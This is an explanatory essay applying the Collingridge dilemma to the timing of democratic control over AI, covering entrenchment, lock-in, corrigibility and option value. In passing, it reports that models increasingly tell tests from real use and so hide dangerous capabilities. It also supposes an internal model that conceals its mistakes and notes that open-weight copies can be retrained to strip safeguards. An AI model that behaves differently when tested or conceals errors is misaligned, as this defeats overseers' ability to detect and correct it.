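# The Collingridge dilemma and the timing of democratic control over AI

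## What the Collingridge dilemma says

The Collingridge dilemma is an argument about when a society can control a technology. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do (the knowledge problem). Later they know about the harm, but so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive (the control problem).

The dilemma is named after David Collingridge, who worked in the Technology Policy Unit of the University of Aston in Britain and set out the argument in his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, calls him an obscure academic but says his book set the tone of many later debates about technology assessment, the practice of studying a technology's likely effects in advance. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that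 writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but engage little with the reasoning around it. Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, similarly complains that people remember Collingridge for the dilemma and forget that he wanted to find ways of governing despite it.

Collingridge began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's unwanted effects, which Croy (1996) quotes in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. First, "It must be known that a technology has, or will have, harmful effects." Second, someone must be able to change the technology in a way that avoids those effects. These conditions tend to be met at different times, so attempts at control are, in Collingridge's words, "difficult, and not rarely impossible". At the start, people can change the technology, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social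 consequences" to warrant doing so. Once the consequences show, control is "costly and slow".

According to the book's preface, change is slow because the technology has become "so much part of the whole economic and social fabric" (quoted in *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing*). Collingridge calls this entrenchment. Other technologies, investments, habits and interests come to depend on the technology, so changing it means changing them too.

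### The car in 1908

Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the car. In 1908, as Croy retells it, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution, lead in gasoline, the drain on non-renewable resources or the effects on social life. Today the damage is well known, but cars are hard to change. Collingridge called the early problem the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the later one the "control horn".

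The parliamentary record of that year fits the example only partly. Hansard (1908), the official report of debates in the British Parliament, records a short exchange on motor cars on 20 July. Harold Cox complained that fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed road surfaces, and asked the government to consider banning from public roads any vehicle able to exceed fifteen miles an hour on level ground. Cathcart Wason wanted a date after which no car capable of more than twenty miles an hour could be registered. Another member, Molteno, pointed out that an automatic governor could limit a car to any speed. John Burns, answering for the Local Government Board, declined to adopt such restrictions. A Royal Commission had examined compulsory mechanical limits in detail and opposed them, and Burns, an engineer, knew how people tampered with governors. However, he said that local authorities had submitted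 sixty-nine applications for lower speed limits, including one for two miles an hour, and that he had granted most of them.

So Parliament knew in 1908 that cars brought dust, worn roads and speed, and it had fairly cheap remedies available, as Collingridge's account of the early stage would predict. But nobody in the exchange mentioned exhaust fumes or fuel, and one member thought the bicycle more dangerous. The knowledge problem here was that members saw the nuisances already on the road but not the effects that would later matter most.

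The exchange also casts some doubt on the idea that the car was still easy to control. Watt, a Glasgow member, assumed it was "impossible to do away with motor cars entirely" and asked instead for tarred roads, which would have dealt with the dust by adapting the road to the car. One afternoon's questions cannot show how entrenched the car was, but they suggest that some resistance to change had built up by the date Collingridge chose for easy change, and that the early stage gradually becomes the late one.

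### The argument in premises

Collingridge called his difficulty a dilemma without ever laying it out in the logical form of one. Croy did this for him, twice. The first reconstruction turns on the age of the technology:

1. Either a technology is at an early stage, when no one knows what changes to make, or it is at a late stage, when change is expensive, difficult and time-consuming.
2. If it is at an early stage, control is not possible.
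3. If it is at a late stage, control is not feasible.
4. Therefore control is either not possible or not feasible.

The second turns on what the would-be controller does:

1. Either one tries to control a technology by predicting its consequences early, or one tries to control it by reacting to consequences as they unfold.
2. If one predicts, the attempt fails because the predictions are unreliable.
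3. If one reacts, the attempt fails because the technology has become rigid.
4. Therefore the attempt fails, either through unreliable prediction or through rigidity.

Both have the same valid form (P or Q; if P then R; if Q then S; therefore R or S), so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Forecasters reject the claim that early predictions are too unreliable to use. Collingridge himself addressed the claim that late change must fail by proposing to favour technologies with high corrigibility, meaning that people can discover a mistaken decision and correct it quickly and at little cost. Croy rejects the opening "either … or". He argues that many technologies are neither wholly unpredictable nor understood too late, because people can predict their effects to some degree while there is still time to act on them.

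The reconstructions are clearer than Collingridge's own sentence, but they are also stronger, which changes what follows from the argument. In the first, early control "is not possible". Collingridge, however, described the early stage as the time when people can control a technology but lack a justification for acting and an idea of which change to make. A government could impose a speed limit on a new technology, for example, without knowing whether speed was the problem. In the second reconstruction, every attempt at control fails, whereas Collingridge's phrase "difficult, and not rarely impossible" allows that some attempts succeed. His description of late control as "costly and slow" also fits many successful attempts.

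Changes in timing or policy can help only if control is difficult rather than impossible. In that case, the degree of difficulty matters, and it is worth looking for ways to learn about a technology's effects sooner or keep it easier to change. The historical record favours the view that control is difficult but possible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies have managed such dangers, traces Collingridge's argument to the experience of the 1960s and 1970s, chiefly with nuclear power and the main sources of air and water pollution, and to a longer history of the car. It argues that the decades since then refute the extreme claim that adequate control is impossible, though the tension between knowledge and control remains real and widespread. Countries did clean up cars, for example, though they began only after putting millions of dirty ones on the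 road.

### Time, knowledge and power

The premises rest on assumptions that Collingridge mostly left unstated. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) identify three, which later critics have disputed.

Collingridge's argument depends on the assumption that a technology passes from an early phase into a late one, as if it moved along a chain from science to the market and was easier to steer at the scientific end. Liebert and Schmidt remark that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. That vagueness is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, because a legislature that wants to act early needs a way to tell whether it still can.

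The dilemma rests partly on the assumption that control depends on factual knowledge of a technology's consequences, and that this knowledge comes as the technology spreads. Collingridge thought a technology's development depended on "a whole bundle of unknown factors" and that nobody could foresee it in any detail.

The argument also assumes that an actor, typically a government, stands outside the technology and has the power to direct it at first but later loses that power. In his famous sentence, Collingridge refers to a stage when a technology "can be controlled" but does not say by whom.

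Genus and Stirling explain Collingridge's "social control" as the extent to which people and interests usually shut out of decisions can shape the direction of innovation, at the expense of the incumbents who ordinarily decide it. Democratic control over AI similarly means that citizens and their representatives can set, change or stop the technology's course. A company that quietly withdraws a dangerous product exercises control, perhaps wisely, but not democratic control. The difference also matters for timing. If a company learns of a danger two years before the public does, it has two years to make informed choices that the public cannot. By the time voters and legislators hear of the problem, their chance to act early may have passed.

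### Risk and ignorance

The natural response to the knowledge problem is to forecast better, and much effort was going into forecasting when Collingridge wrote. The US Congress had set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. *Aligning sustainability assessment with responsible research and innovation* describes the purpose of technology assessment as anticipating social and technical problems to reduce the burden on societies of learning by trial and error. A new applied science of risk had also developed since the late 1960s. Its aim, according to Hansson (2005) in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, was to produce knowledge about risks that was as exact as possible.

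Collingridge thought that prediction could not provide the way out. His reason rests on a distinction between risk and ignorance. In a decision under risk, the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes of each option and give each outcome a probability. Bayesian decision theory, the standard mathematical treatment, then recommends the option with the highest expected value:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

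Each v is the value of an outcome, good or bad, and each p is its probability. New evidence changes the probabilities and may change the choice. This calculation requires a complete list of outcomes. In a decision under ignorance, the decision-maker cannot list all the outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities, so the sum is missing terms.

A careful analyst in 1908 might have estimated the cost of the dust, collisions and road repairs that cars would cause, and then improved each estimate with better data. The total would still have left out the harm from leaded gasoline, which had not yet been invented and did not go on sale until the 1920s. Improving the estimates could even have misled people, by making the total seem precise when it omitted one of the largest costs.

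Collingridge followed Karl Popper, the philosopher of science who held that evidence can show a theory to be false but can never prove it true. He applied the same idea to decisions, arguing that people can discover that a decision was wrong but cannot justify it beforehand. On his view, it is sensible to prepare for error because no amount of analysis will rule it out. Genus and Stirling note that he was criticizing what he called the "justificationist school" in decision-making, philosophy and political science.

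The case against forecasting is persuasive for a technology whose effects depend on later inventions and on how millions of people use it, but less so as a general rule. Croy observes that Collingridge used "ignorance" in two senses. In formal decision theory, it means being unable to know every possible future state of the world. In practical cases, it means being unable to predict a technology's consequences well enough to warrant controlling it. The formal kind is nearly always present, but it does not imply the practical kind. A government that cannot list everything a factory will do to a town may still know enough about one poison in its waste to stop the discharge. Ignorance also comes in degrees. In Croy's example, the electric car of 1990 was new in some ways, but people could forecast its consequences far better than they could have forecast those of the car in 1908. Collingridge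 gave no test for when a technology is new enough for his argument to apply in full.

### The evidence dilemma in AI

AI policymakers face a version of this problem called the "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment produced with guidance from more than a hundred experts. General-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

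Bengio and colleagues describe Collingridge's timing problem with a slightly different emphasis. Collingridge worried that early control would lack justification, and they add that a bad early rule can become hard to remove. When control comes late, Collingridge stressed the difficulty of changing the technology, while they stress the damage that may occur during the wait. Rapid adoption makes both problems worse. By their account, people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, with at least 700 million using the leading systems every week by early 2026, so the period in which change is easy may be short. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the Collingridge dilemma with the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The two are distinct, since a legislature could move as fast as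 the technology and still not know what to do.

AI may differ from the car of 1908, though, because a handful of companies may already have some of the knowledge the public lacks, whereas nobody had the missing knowledge about the car. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without releasing it to the public. Internal risk evidence is what a developer knows about the dangers of its models from tests, incidents, training, internal use and the concerns of its staff. There is an information asymmetry when developers hold such evidence and governments and the public do not. A remedy for this is easier to name than one for ignorance that everyone shares, because the developer can disclose what it knows.

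Early disclosure means giving internal risk evidence to outsiders while people can still change the technology with only moderate difficulty. It could let the public learn what the developer knows at roughly the same time as the developer, but it could not reveal what the developer has failed to find out, which may be a good deal. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection before release. Disclosure alone also would not give a legislature the authority, votes or technical means to change anything. Whether early disclosure would solve the Collingridge dilemma for AI therefore depends on how much of the knowledge problem is a problem of access, and on whether those who receive the evidence can act on it before the technology becomes too difficult to change.

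## Why technologies become harder to control

Learning of a danger early is useful only if it is still practical to act on it. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that proves mistaken. Genus and Stirling find five things in his work that raise control cost: entrenchment, competition, dogmatism among experts, large scale, and a planning trap he called the hedging circle. Age alone does not raise it, and several of these factors can set in before the public has heard of the technology.

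### Interdependence between technologies

Entrenchment begins when technologies depend on one another. *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. A railway that changed its gauge alone would lose those connections, so it would have to persuade its neighbours to change too, along with everyone who had built wagons to fit. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), counts the narrow gauge of British railways among the technologies that people adopted for sound engineering reasons and later found hard to abandon. By 1915 the American economist Thorstein Veblen was mocking the "silly little bobtail carriages" of British goods traffic, which had been good enough until American and German railways outgrew them.

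An entrenched technology can still develop. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* compares it to a train on a track, which keeps moving but only along the rails. For decades, cars became faster and more comfortable without becoming any less dependent on oil.

People also come to depend on a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the groups that form around a technology and develop an interest in keeping it. Their members need not have invented it or even like it. A commuter who has bought a house ten miles from the nearest station, for example, has a stake in the car and will probably vote to protect its use.

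### Competition and dogmatism

Collingridge worried about competition in which everyone has accepted the same technology as the future and competes only to do it better. Such rivals don't offer alternatives, as steam engines, electric motors and gasoline engines did when they competed to power the car in the 1890s. According to Genus and Stirling, such competition can arise between companies, countries or regional blocs, and it narrows the options and dulls the critical judgment of influential people. A company that stopped to explore another design would fall behind on the one measure its rivals and investors were watching.

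Experts can make technologies harder to control. Collingridge thought they tended to be too optimistic, too narrowly technical and too close to the large organisations that commissioned their work. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings were the basis for an erroneous limit on safe exposure. When one expert dominates a field, or official secrecy protects the key facts from criticism, few people can catch such an error. Dogmatism therefore worsens both the knowledge problem and the control problem, because the technology keeps spreading while the harm goes unnoticed.

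This cause applies only partly to AI. AI has plenty of expert critics, including many who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, so no single authority can settle what counts as safe. But most of those critics work outside the frontier developers and cannot examine the evidence the developers hold.

### Large scale and the hedging circle

Collingridge looked for four signs that a technology was too large to correct easily: a long lead time, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. Such projects may bring economies of scale once they are running, but if building them was a mistake, society finds out late and pays a great deal to correct it.

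Long lead times alone can cause trouble, as electricity supply shows. Suppose a power company needs ten years to build a plant and demand has been growing by 7% a year. If the trend continues, demand will nearly double before the plant opens (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97), so the company has to start building now. If growth then slows to 2%, demand will rise by only about 22%, but the company will have spent much of the money before anyone can be sure that growth has slowed. A company that could add small units within a year would make a smaller mistake and discover it sooner.

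The hedging circle makes overbuilding more likely. Planners do not know what future demand will be, but they regard a shortage of power as a worse error than a surplus, so they adopt a generous forecast and meet it with the kind of large plant they already have. Customers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which seems to confirm the forecast and justify the next round of building. Expanding the existing system looks safer than investing in efficiency or in smaller, scattered generators, because the planners have considered the harm from a shortage but not the risks of relying on one kind of supply.

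Demand does not always catch up with the forecast. InfrastructureNews, a New Zealand trade publication, recounts how the Washington Public Power Supply System in the United States began building five nuclear plants because regional demand had grown by 7% a year for twenty years, but the forecasts turned out to be wrong. RMI, an American energy research institute, found that over at least a decade planners had overestimated demand by about one percentage point for each year of the forecast, which puts a ten-year forecast more than 10% too high. Both errors could have occurred without hedging. The forecasters behind the nuclear plants assumed that the old trend would continue, and RMI attributes the later overestimates partly to lasting changes in the US economy, which now uses less energy for what it produces. In both cases demand did not rise to meet the forecasts, and somebody still had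 to pay for the plants.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

A technology can also become rigid without large plants or dogmatic experts, because each new user makes it more attractive to the next. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models this with two technologies, A and B, that both improve as more people adopt them. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently adopts whichever technology is better for them at that moment. Half of the users prefer A and half prefer B, but all of them also benefit more from a technology the more people have already chosen it (*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*).

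Take a user who values A at 10 and B at 7, and who gains 0.1 for each earlier adopter of the chosen option. If n_A people have adopted A and n_B have adopted B, this user's payoffs are:

A: 10 + 0.1 n_A

B: 7 + 0.1 n_B

People who naturally prefer A get a higher payoff from B when 0.1(n_B − n_A) exceeds 3, that is, when B leads by more than 30 adopters. From then on everyone chooses B, so its lead grows with each new adopter. Arthur calls this lock-in. If people who prefer B have the mirror-image values (10 for B and 7 for A), A locks in once it leads by more than 30 adopters.

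Until one side reaches that point, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, as if someone were tossing a coin. If users who are exactly indifferent stay with their natural favourite, the chance that A eventually wins is:

P(A wins) = (x + 31) / 62

Here x is A's lead, which is negative when A is behind. The table shows the results as B moves ahead, and the subsidy needed to get a new user who naturally prefers A to choose A.

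| B's lead | Chance that A wins without a subsidy | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none |
| 10 | 34% | none |
| 20 | 18% | none |
| 31 | 0% | just over 0.1 |
| 100 | 0% | just over 7 |
| 1,000 | 0% | just over 97 |

The two technologies are equally good at the start, but one is certain to take the whole market, after 961 adoptions on average, and small accidents can decide which. After the first hundred users, one technology will often be ten ahead by chance alone, which raises its probability of winning from one in two to about two in three. In his 1983 version of the argument, Arthur imagined an island where drivers may use either side of the road until one side becomes dominant, and where a dog running into the road at the right moment might permanently decide which side that is.

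The subsidy column illustrates the control problem. Suppose B causes some harm that nobody notices until B is a thousand users ahead. At the start, persuading a few people to choose A would have been enough to change the odds. Now a government would have to pay each newcomer nearly ten times what A was originally worth to its keenest users to get them to choose it. Arthur likewise concluded that once a technology has locked in, small subsidies to its rival achieve nothing, while large ones may drive out the winner altogether. A government could also ban B and move everyone to A at once, roughly as a law sets which side of the road people drive on. Lock-in therefore still leaves room for stronger measures, and countries did eventually make their cars cleaner.

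Arthur also applied his argument to cars. He thought steam might have served as well as gasoline, or better, if engineers had developed it as far. In North America, gasoline seems to have gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs were temporarily ahead of their steam rivals. If he is right, the choice of engine was already hard to reverse ten years before 1908, the year Collingridge used to illustrate the early stage.

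Arthur's model is a simplification in which nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, and their advantages keep growing with each adopter. If those advantages level off, both technologies can survive. Arthur also noted that most ways of generating power become more expensive as they spread (the best dam sites go first, for example). The rigidity of electricity supply therefore owes more to Collingridge's causes than to advantages that grow with adoption. Arthur wrote that a technology more often wins because it suits the conditions of the time than by luck, and that by the time those conditions change, users and supporting machinery have adapted to it.

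### Model versions and published weights

How far these causes apply to AI depends on what someone is trying to change. A model version is much easier to withdraw than the product built on it, and a product is easier to change than the company behind it. A capability that other developers can reproduce may be the hardest to control.

Frontier developers usually keep their models on servers that they own or rent, and customers send requests over the internet. To withdraw a version, the developer stops running it or sends the requests to a different one, without having to collect anything from customers. One company can therefore move all its customers on the same day, whereas Arthur's users each chose alone and kept what they had chosen. Some customers will be annoyed, and businesses that tested their software with the old version will have to test it again, but the control cost is far below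 that of recalling a car.

The developer can easily withdraw a version of its AI system, but anyone else has to act through the developer. A government that wanted the version removed would have to persuade the developer or order it to act. Withdrawal may also leave the underlying fault in place if the fault came from a training method that the developer keeps using for the next version.

An AI model becomes much harder to control once its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone who downloads the file of weights can run the model on hardware that the developer does not control and make perfect copies for others. The developer cannot switch those copies off and has no complete list of who holds them. It can delete the file from its own website, but existing copies will keep working and their holders can put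 them back online. Holders can also train the model further, including to remove its safeguards. If the developer later issues a corrected version, only those who want the correction will install it. Even leaded gasoline was easier to get rid of in this respect, because the remaining supply was used up after refiners stopped making it.

Governments keep some control after a developer publishes a model's weights. The largest models need expensive hardware, so at first many more people can download one than can run it, and governments can regulate the companies that offer it as a service. They can also punish particular uses. These measures may limit the damage, but they cannot undo the release. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says in *The closing window for AI governance* that open weights spread innovation and access but could also weaken security if defences do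 not keep up with what attackers can do. A developer that publishes the weights therefore makes an irreversible choice under ignorance, whereas one that keeps them can still publish later.

### Products and companies

A chatbot or coding assistant outlasts the model versions it runs on, and people's habits form mostly around the product. Hundreds of millions of people now use the leading systems every week. Businesses also entrench AI by reorganising work around it. CFG cites the language-learning company Duolingo, which in 2025 required teams to prove that AI could not do a job before they hired a person, and planned to stop using contractors for work that AI could do. If the contractors find other jobs and the company loses the knowledge of how to manage them, it cannot easily go back to using contractors.

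Arthur's kind of lock-in is probably weaker here, because many customers can switch chatbots easily. A business may be able to replace any particular AI product but still need one. A regulator could then remove a dangerous product with fairly little disruption if a safer substitute existed. A rule that affected all such products at once would be much more disruptive, and both their customers and their makers would oppose it.

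For the companies, the clearest sign of entrenchment is how much they have spent and promised to spend. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to invest more than $720 billion in 2026, mainly in AI infrastructure, which Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, puts at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Spending is still rising. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before.

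Commitments for future years are larger still. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. Meta has committed more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data-center leases that have not yet begun, with payments spread over up to thirty years. These totals somewhat overstate investment in AI because they include items such as consumer devices and content licences. The companies also do not all count commitments the same way.

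A company with a thirty-year lease on a data center must pay rent even if the models running there prove unsafe. It therefore needs AI revenue for many years, as do the landlords, builders, power suppliers and lenders who have planned around it. High valuations also give people a stake in AI profits, because a rule that cast doubt on those profits would cost employees and pension funds that hold the shares. Groups with such stakes obstruct late attempts to control a technology, and in AI they are forming while there is still little evidence about risk.

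Large data centers have most of Collingridge's four signs of inflexible scale. But they are more flexible than nuclear plants in one respect, because their owners can use them for many kinds of computing and can run a safer model on the same machines. The investment entrenches AI in general more than it entrenches any particular design, so a government will probably find it easier to insist on different models than on fewer data centers.

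There may be a hedging circle in AI as well. If executives consider a shortage of computing power a worse mistake than a surplus, they will build for a high forecast and then have a strong reason to use the spare capacity by cutting prices or adding AI to products people already use. The resulting growth would look much like demand that arose on its own. The evidence so far is mixed. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which suggests it had too little capacity, not too much. But IT之家 reports that free cash flow, the money left after investment, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta, and investors are waiting to see returns. Investors could break the circle, though for financial reasons rather than because of any danger to the public.

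### Capabilities that others can reproduce

A company could withdraw a dangerous model, or even go out of business, without removing the capability from the world. Other developers may have read the same research, hired some of the same people or found the method themselves. Once they know the capability is possible, they also have more reason to try to build it.

Reproducing a capability also gets cheaper. CFG cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the algorithms behind language models become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $90 million today would cost $30 million next year, $10 million the year after and about $3.3 million the year after that, even if chip prices stayed the same. A policy that relies on only a few companies being able to afford a capability will therefore work only for a limited time.

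Rafols, van Zwanenberg and colleagues argue in *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009) that a government can imagine steering a technology when the companies involved are few and easy to identify. Nanomaterials have no single point of control, because manufacturers in many industries put the same material to unrelated uses and any of them may find a new one. Rafols and colleagues recommend influencing the uses instead, for example through public purchasing and building regulations. A new AI capability may begin with two or three developers, who can agree or be compelled to withhold it, and spread to hundreds of organisations around the world. The comparison is imperfect, because the most advanced AI models still require enormous data centres that small manufacturers do not need. But it suggests that the means of control will have to change as a capability spreads.

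Competition between countries makes collective restraint harder. CFG points out that satellites can locate a large data center but cannot show what its owner is training. A government that stopped its own developers would struggle to confirm that a rival had done the same.

### Entrenchment before release

People form habits around a product, and other businesses come to depend on it, only after its release. Other factors that make AI harder to control begin earlier. A company signs leases and orders chips before it has trained the models that will use them, and it faces pressure from rivals both before and after release. Secrecy is also strongest before release, so overconfident judgments by the company's staff may meet little criticism.

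Internal deployment creates a kind of interdependence that the car of 1908 did not have. CFG reported in mid-2025 that leading developers were using their models to debug code, design experiments, generate training data and write some of the software that tests other models. Such use has expanded since. If engineers relied on an unreleased model for most of their programming and then found that it sometimes conceals its mistakes, withdrawing it would slow down every project that uses it, including the work on its successor. The engineers would also need to check for errors in the code, data and tests it had already produced. A model can therefore be hard to control inside the company before it has any outside customers.

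AI-assisted research could also shorten the time available for control. CFG estimates that the effective computing power used for training grows 12- to 15-fold a year, once better algorithms are combined with a four- to fivefold annual increase in computing power itself. It expects this growth to speed up as models take over more of the research. The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act. Even at the lower rate, effective computing power would grow more than 1,700-fold in three years (12³ = 1,728), although a model trained with it would not be 1,700 times as useful or dangerous. CFG also warns that the Act may have come too early in some respects and will be difficult to amend.

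Before releasing a model, a developer can cancel it without disrupting anyone outside the company, but outsiders may not yet know that it exists.

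## Choosing technologies that can be corrected

If nobody can foresee a technology's harms, and control gets harder as the technology spreads, one remedy is to pick technologies that stay easy to change. This was Collingridge's own answer to his dilemma. He expected people to make mistakes, so he wanted them to prefer decisions they could correct.

### What makes a decision correctable

Collingridge called such decisions corrigible. In the definition Croy quotes, a decision is highly corrigible when people can discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply" and the mistake "imposes only small costs" that they can soon eliminate at little expense.

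Suppose a city can serve a new suburb with either a tram line or buses. Either would be a mistake if few people travelled. The monitoring cost is what the city spends to find this out, for example by counting passengers, and is about the same for both. The error cost is what the mistake costs while it lasts, such as the wages of people driving empty vehicles. The response time is how long the city takes to correct the mistake, perhaps a few weeks for a bus route and several years for a tram line. The control cost is what the city spends on the correction, which requires only new timetables for the buses but new track for the tram. The tram may still be the better choice, since each driver can carry more people, but the city should be surer of the demand before building it.

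Collingridge used several terms that are easy to confuse with corrigibility. Genus and Stirling explain controllability as how effectively, cheaply and promptly society can redirect a technology's whole course, whereas corrigibility is how easily people can fix a particular error. A bus route is corrigible if the transport department can cancel it within a month, but residents who want fewer buses and more cycle paths may still have no way to bring that change about. Flexibility means keeping several options open. For example, a city with buses, trains and cycle paths depends less on any one of them. A technology is insensitive to error when people can discover and remedy a mistake quickly, and the mistake leaves them little worse off than the right choice would have.

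When the control cost was unknown, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less money if they have to abandon them. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones. Genus and Stirling add that his approach implies governments should not use subsidies or tax breaks to favour one technology over its rivals.

All of this depends on monitoring, which Croy considers perhaps the most important concept in Collingridge's work. Monitoring in Collingridge's sense is a continuous study of a decision's real consequences, including unintended ones, "with the aim of finding error". It differs from an ordinary evaluation, which checks whether a technology does its job. Collingridge wanted monitoring to continue even after a technology had become entrenched.

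Corrigibility usually costs money. Small power stations give up economies of scale, and a company that maintains two designs pays for both. Collingridge admitted this cost, and his critics have emphasized it.

### Popper and Lindblom

Collingridge took his belief that error is unavoidable from Popper. Popper also had a short argument against predicting the course of history, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out roughly as follows:

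1. Human knowledge grows, and it affects what people do.
2. Nobody can predict what people will come to know, because anyone who could would know it already.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future of society.

The argument is effective against claims to know the whole future, but it doesn't rule out narrower forecasts. An engineer in 1908, for example, could have predicted that more cars would mean more collisions.

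In politics, Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering". Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* describes this as making small adjustments, learning from the results and adjusting again, instead of redesigning society from a blueprint. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) begins a chapter on the proposal with Popper's advice "to look out for our mistakes".

Collingridge applied this attitude to decisions in general in his Aston thesis, *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making* (1979). He argued that a decision is rational if people have exposed it to criticism, not if it maximises some quantity. Because any decision may prove wrong, he favoured decisions that are easy to reverse and developed ways to measure how reversible they are.

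His other main influence was the American political scientist Charles Lindblom. In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an administrator responsible for policy on inflation. In theory, the administrator would rank every relevant value, list every possible policy and work out which one achieved the most. In practice, the administrator would choose a fairly simple goal, such as stable prices, and compare a few familiar policies, relying heavily on past experience with small steps. The chosen policy would only partly succeed, and the administrator would expect to repeat the process. This approach became known as incrementalism.

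Lindblom also wanted the people affected by a policy to help make it. Genus and Stirling explain that he expected them to keep adjusting to one another, which would prevent some of the worst mistakes of central planning. Collingridge went further and wanted disparate interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". He thought societies should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally. However, a harmful technology becomes harder to correct if every group that benefits from it can veto changes.

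Lindblom's method also fits new technologies less well than familiar policies. His administrator could draw on a long record of earlier measures against inflation, but a technology that has just appeared has no such record. The monitoring that Collingridge emphasizes partly makes up for this, since it creates a record as people use the technology.

Trial and error also requires that people can try again after an error. Derbyshire (2026) discusses the economist G. L. S. Shackle's work on decisions that are "crucial, self-destructive experiments", because making them permanently changes what is possible afterwards. A country that drains a unique wetland to see whether farming pays cannot run the experiment twice. Small steps are therefore useful only if none of them is irreversible in this way.

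Incrementalism has since lost much of its following among scholars. *Incrementalism*, a later review of Lindblom's influence, calls it "a spent intellectual force". Collingridge and Woodhouse had themselves written in 1993 that it had not led to a lively research tradition. That criticism of the research is fair, but incrementalism may still be right.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists found a different reason to prefer reversible decisions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published it in 1974, as did Claude Henry, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it. Imagine that someone must decide whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it. Development is irreversible, its benefits are uncertain, and people will know more about them later. If the owner preserves the land now, either choice remains possible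 when the new information arrives. The option value is what the owner expects to gain from being able to use that information:

Option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

D and P are the later benefits of development and preservation, and E is the expected value. The left term describes an owner who learns the benefits before choosing, and the right term describes one who must choose using only the averages. Choosing after learning is never worse on average, so the option value is never negative.

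Fisher points out that being able to postpone a decision is valuable only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting, and that this information is valuable only if they can still act on it.

The same reasoning applies to an AI release. Suppose that a new model will bring a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 30 if it is harmful, and that the probability of harm is p. The developer has three choices:

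- It can release the model irreversibly, which is worth 10(1 − p) − 30p, or 10 − 40p.
- It can wait until it learns whether the model is safe. The delay cuts the benefit of a safe model to 8, but the developer never releases a harmful one, so waiting is worth 8(1 − p), or 8 − 8p.
- It can release the model in a form that it can recall. A harmful model then causes a net loss of 5, which includes the damage before the recall, so this choice is worth 10(1 − p) − 5p, or 10 − 15p.

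| Choice | Expected value | If p = 0.2 | If p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release irreversibly | 10 − 40p | 2 | 9.2 |
| Wait and learn | 8 − 8p | 6.4 | 7.84 |
| Release with recall | 10 − 15p | 7 | 9.7 |

If the chance of harm, p, is one in five, an irreversible release is worth less than a third as much as waiting. If it is one in fifty, the irreversible release is better, because the delay would probably be unnecessary. The two are equally good when 10 − 40p = 8 − 8p, which gives p = 0.0625, or one chance in sixteen. If the developer can recall the model, release is better than waiting when p is below about 0.286, the solution to 10 − 15p = 8 − 8p. Above that, the developer should wait even with the option of recall.

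Most of the value of waiting comes from what the developer learns. If the developer waits, learns nothing and releases the model anyway, waiting is worth 8 × 0.8 − 30 × 0.2 = 0.4 at p = 0.2. Waiting is worth 6.4 if the developer does learn, so the option value is the difference, 6. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. A pause in AI releases would therefore be worth much more if researchers used it to test the models.

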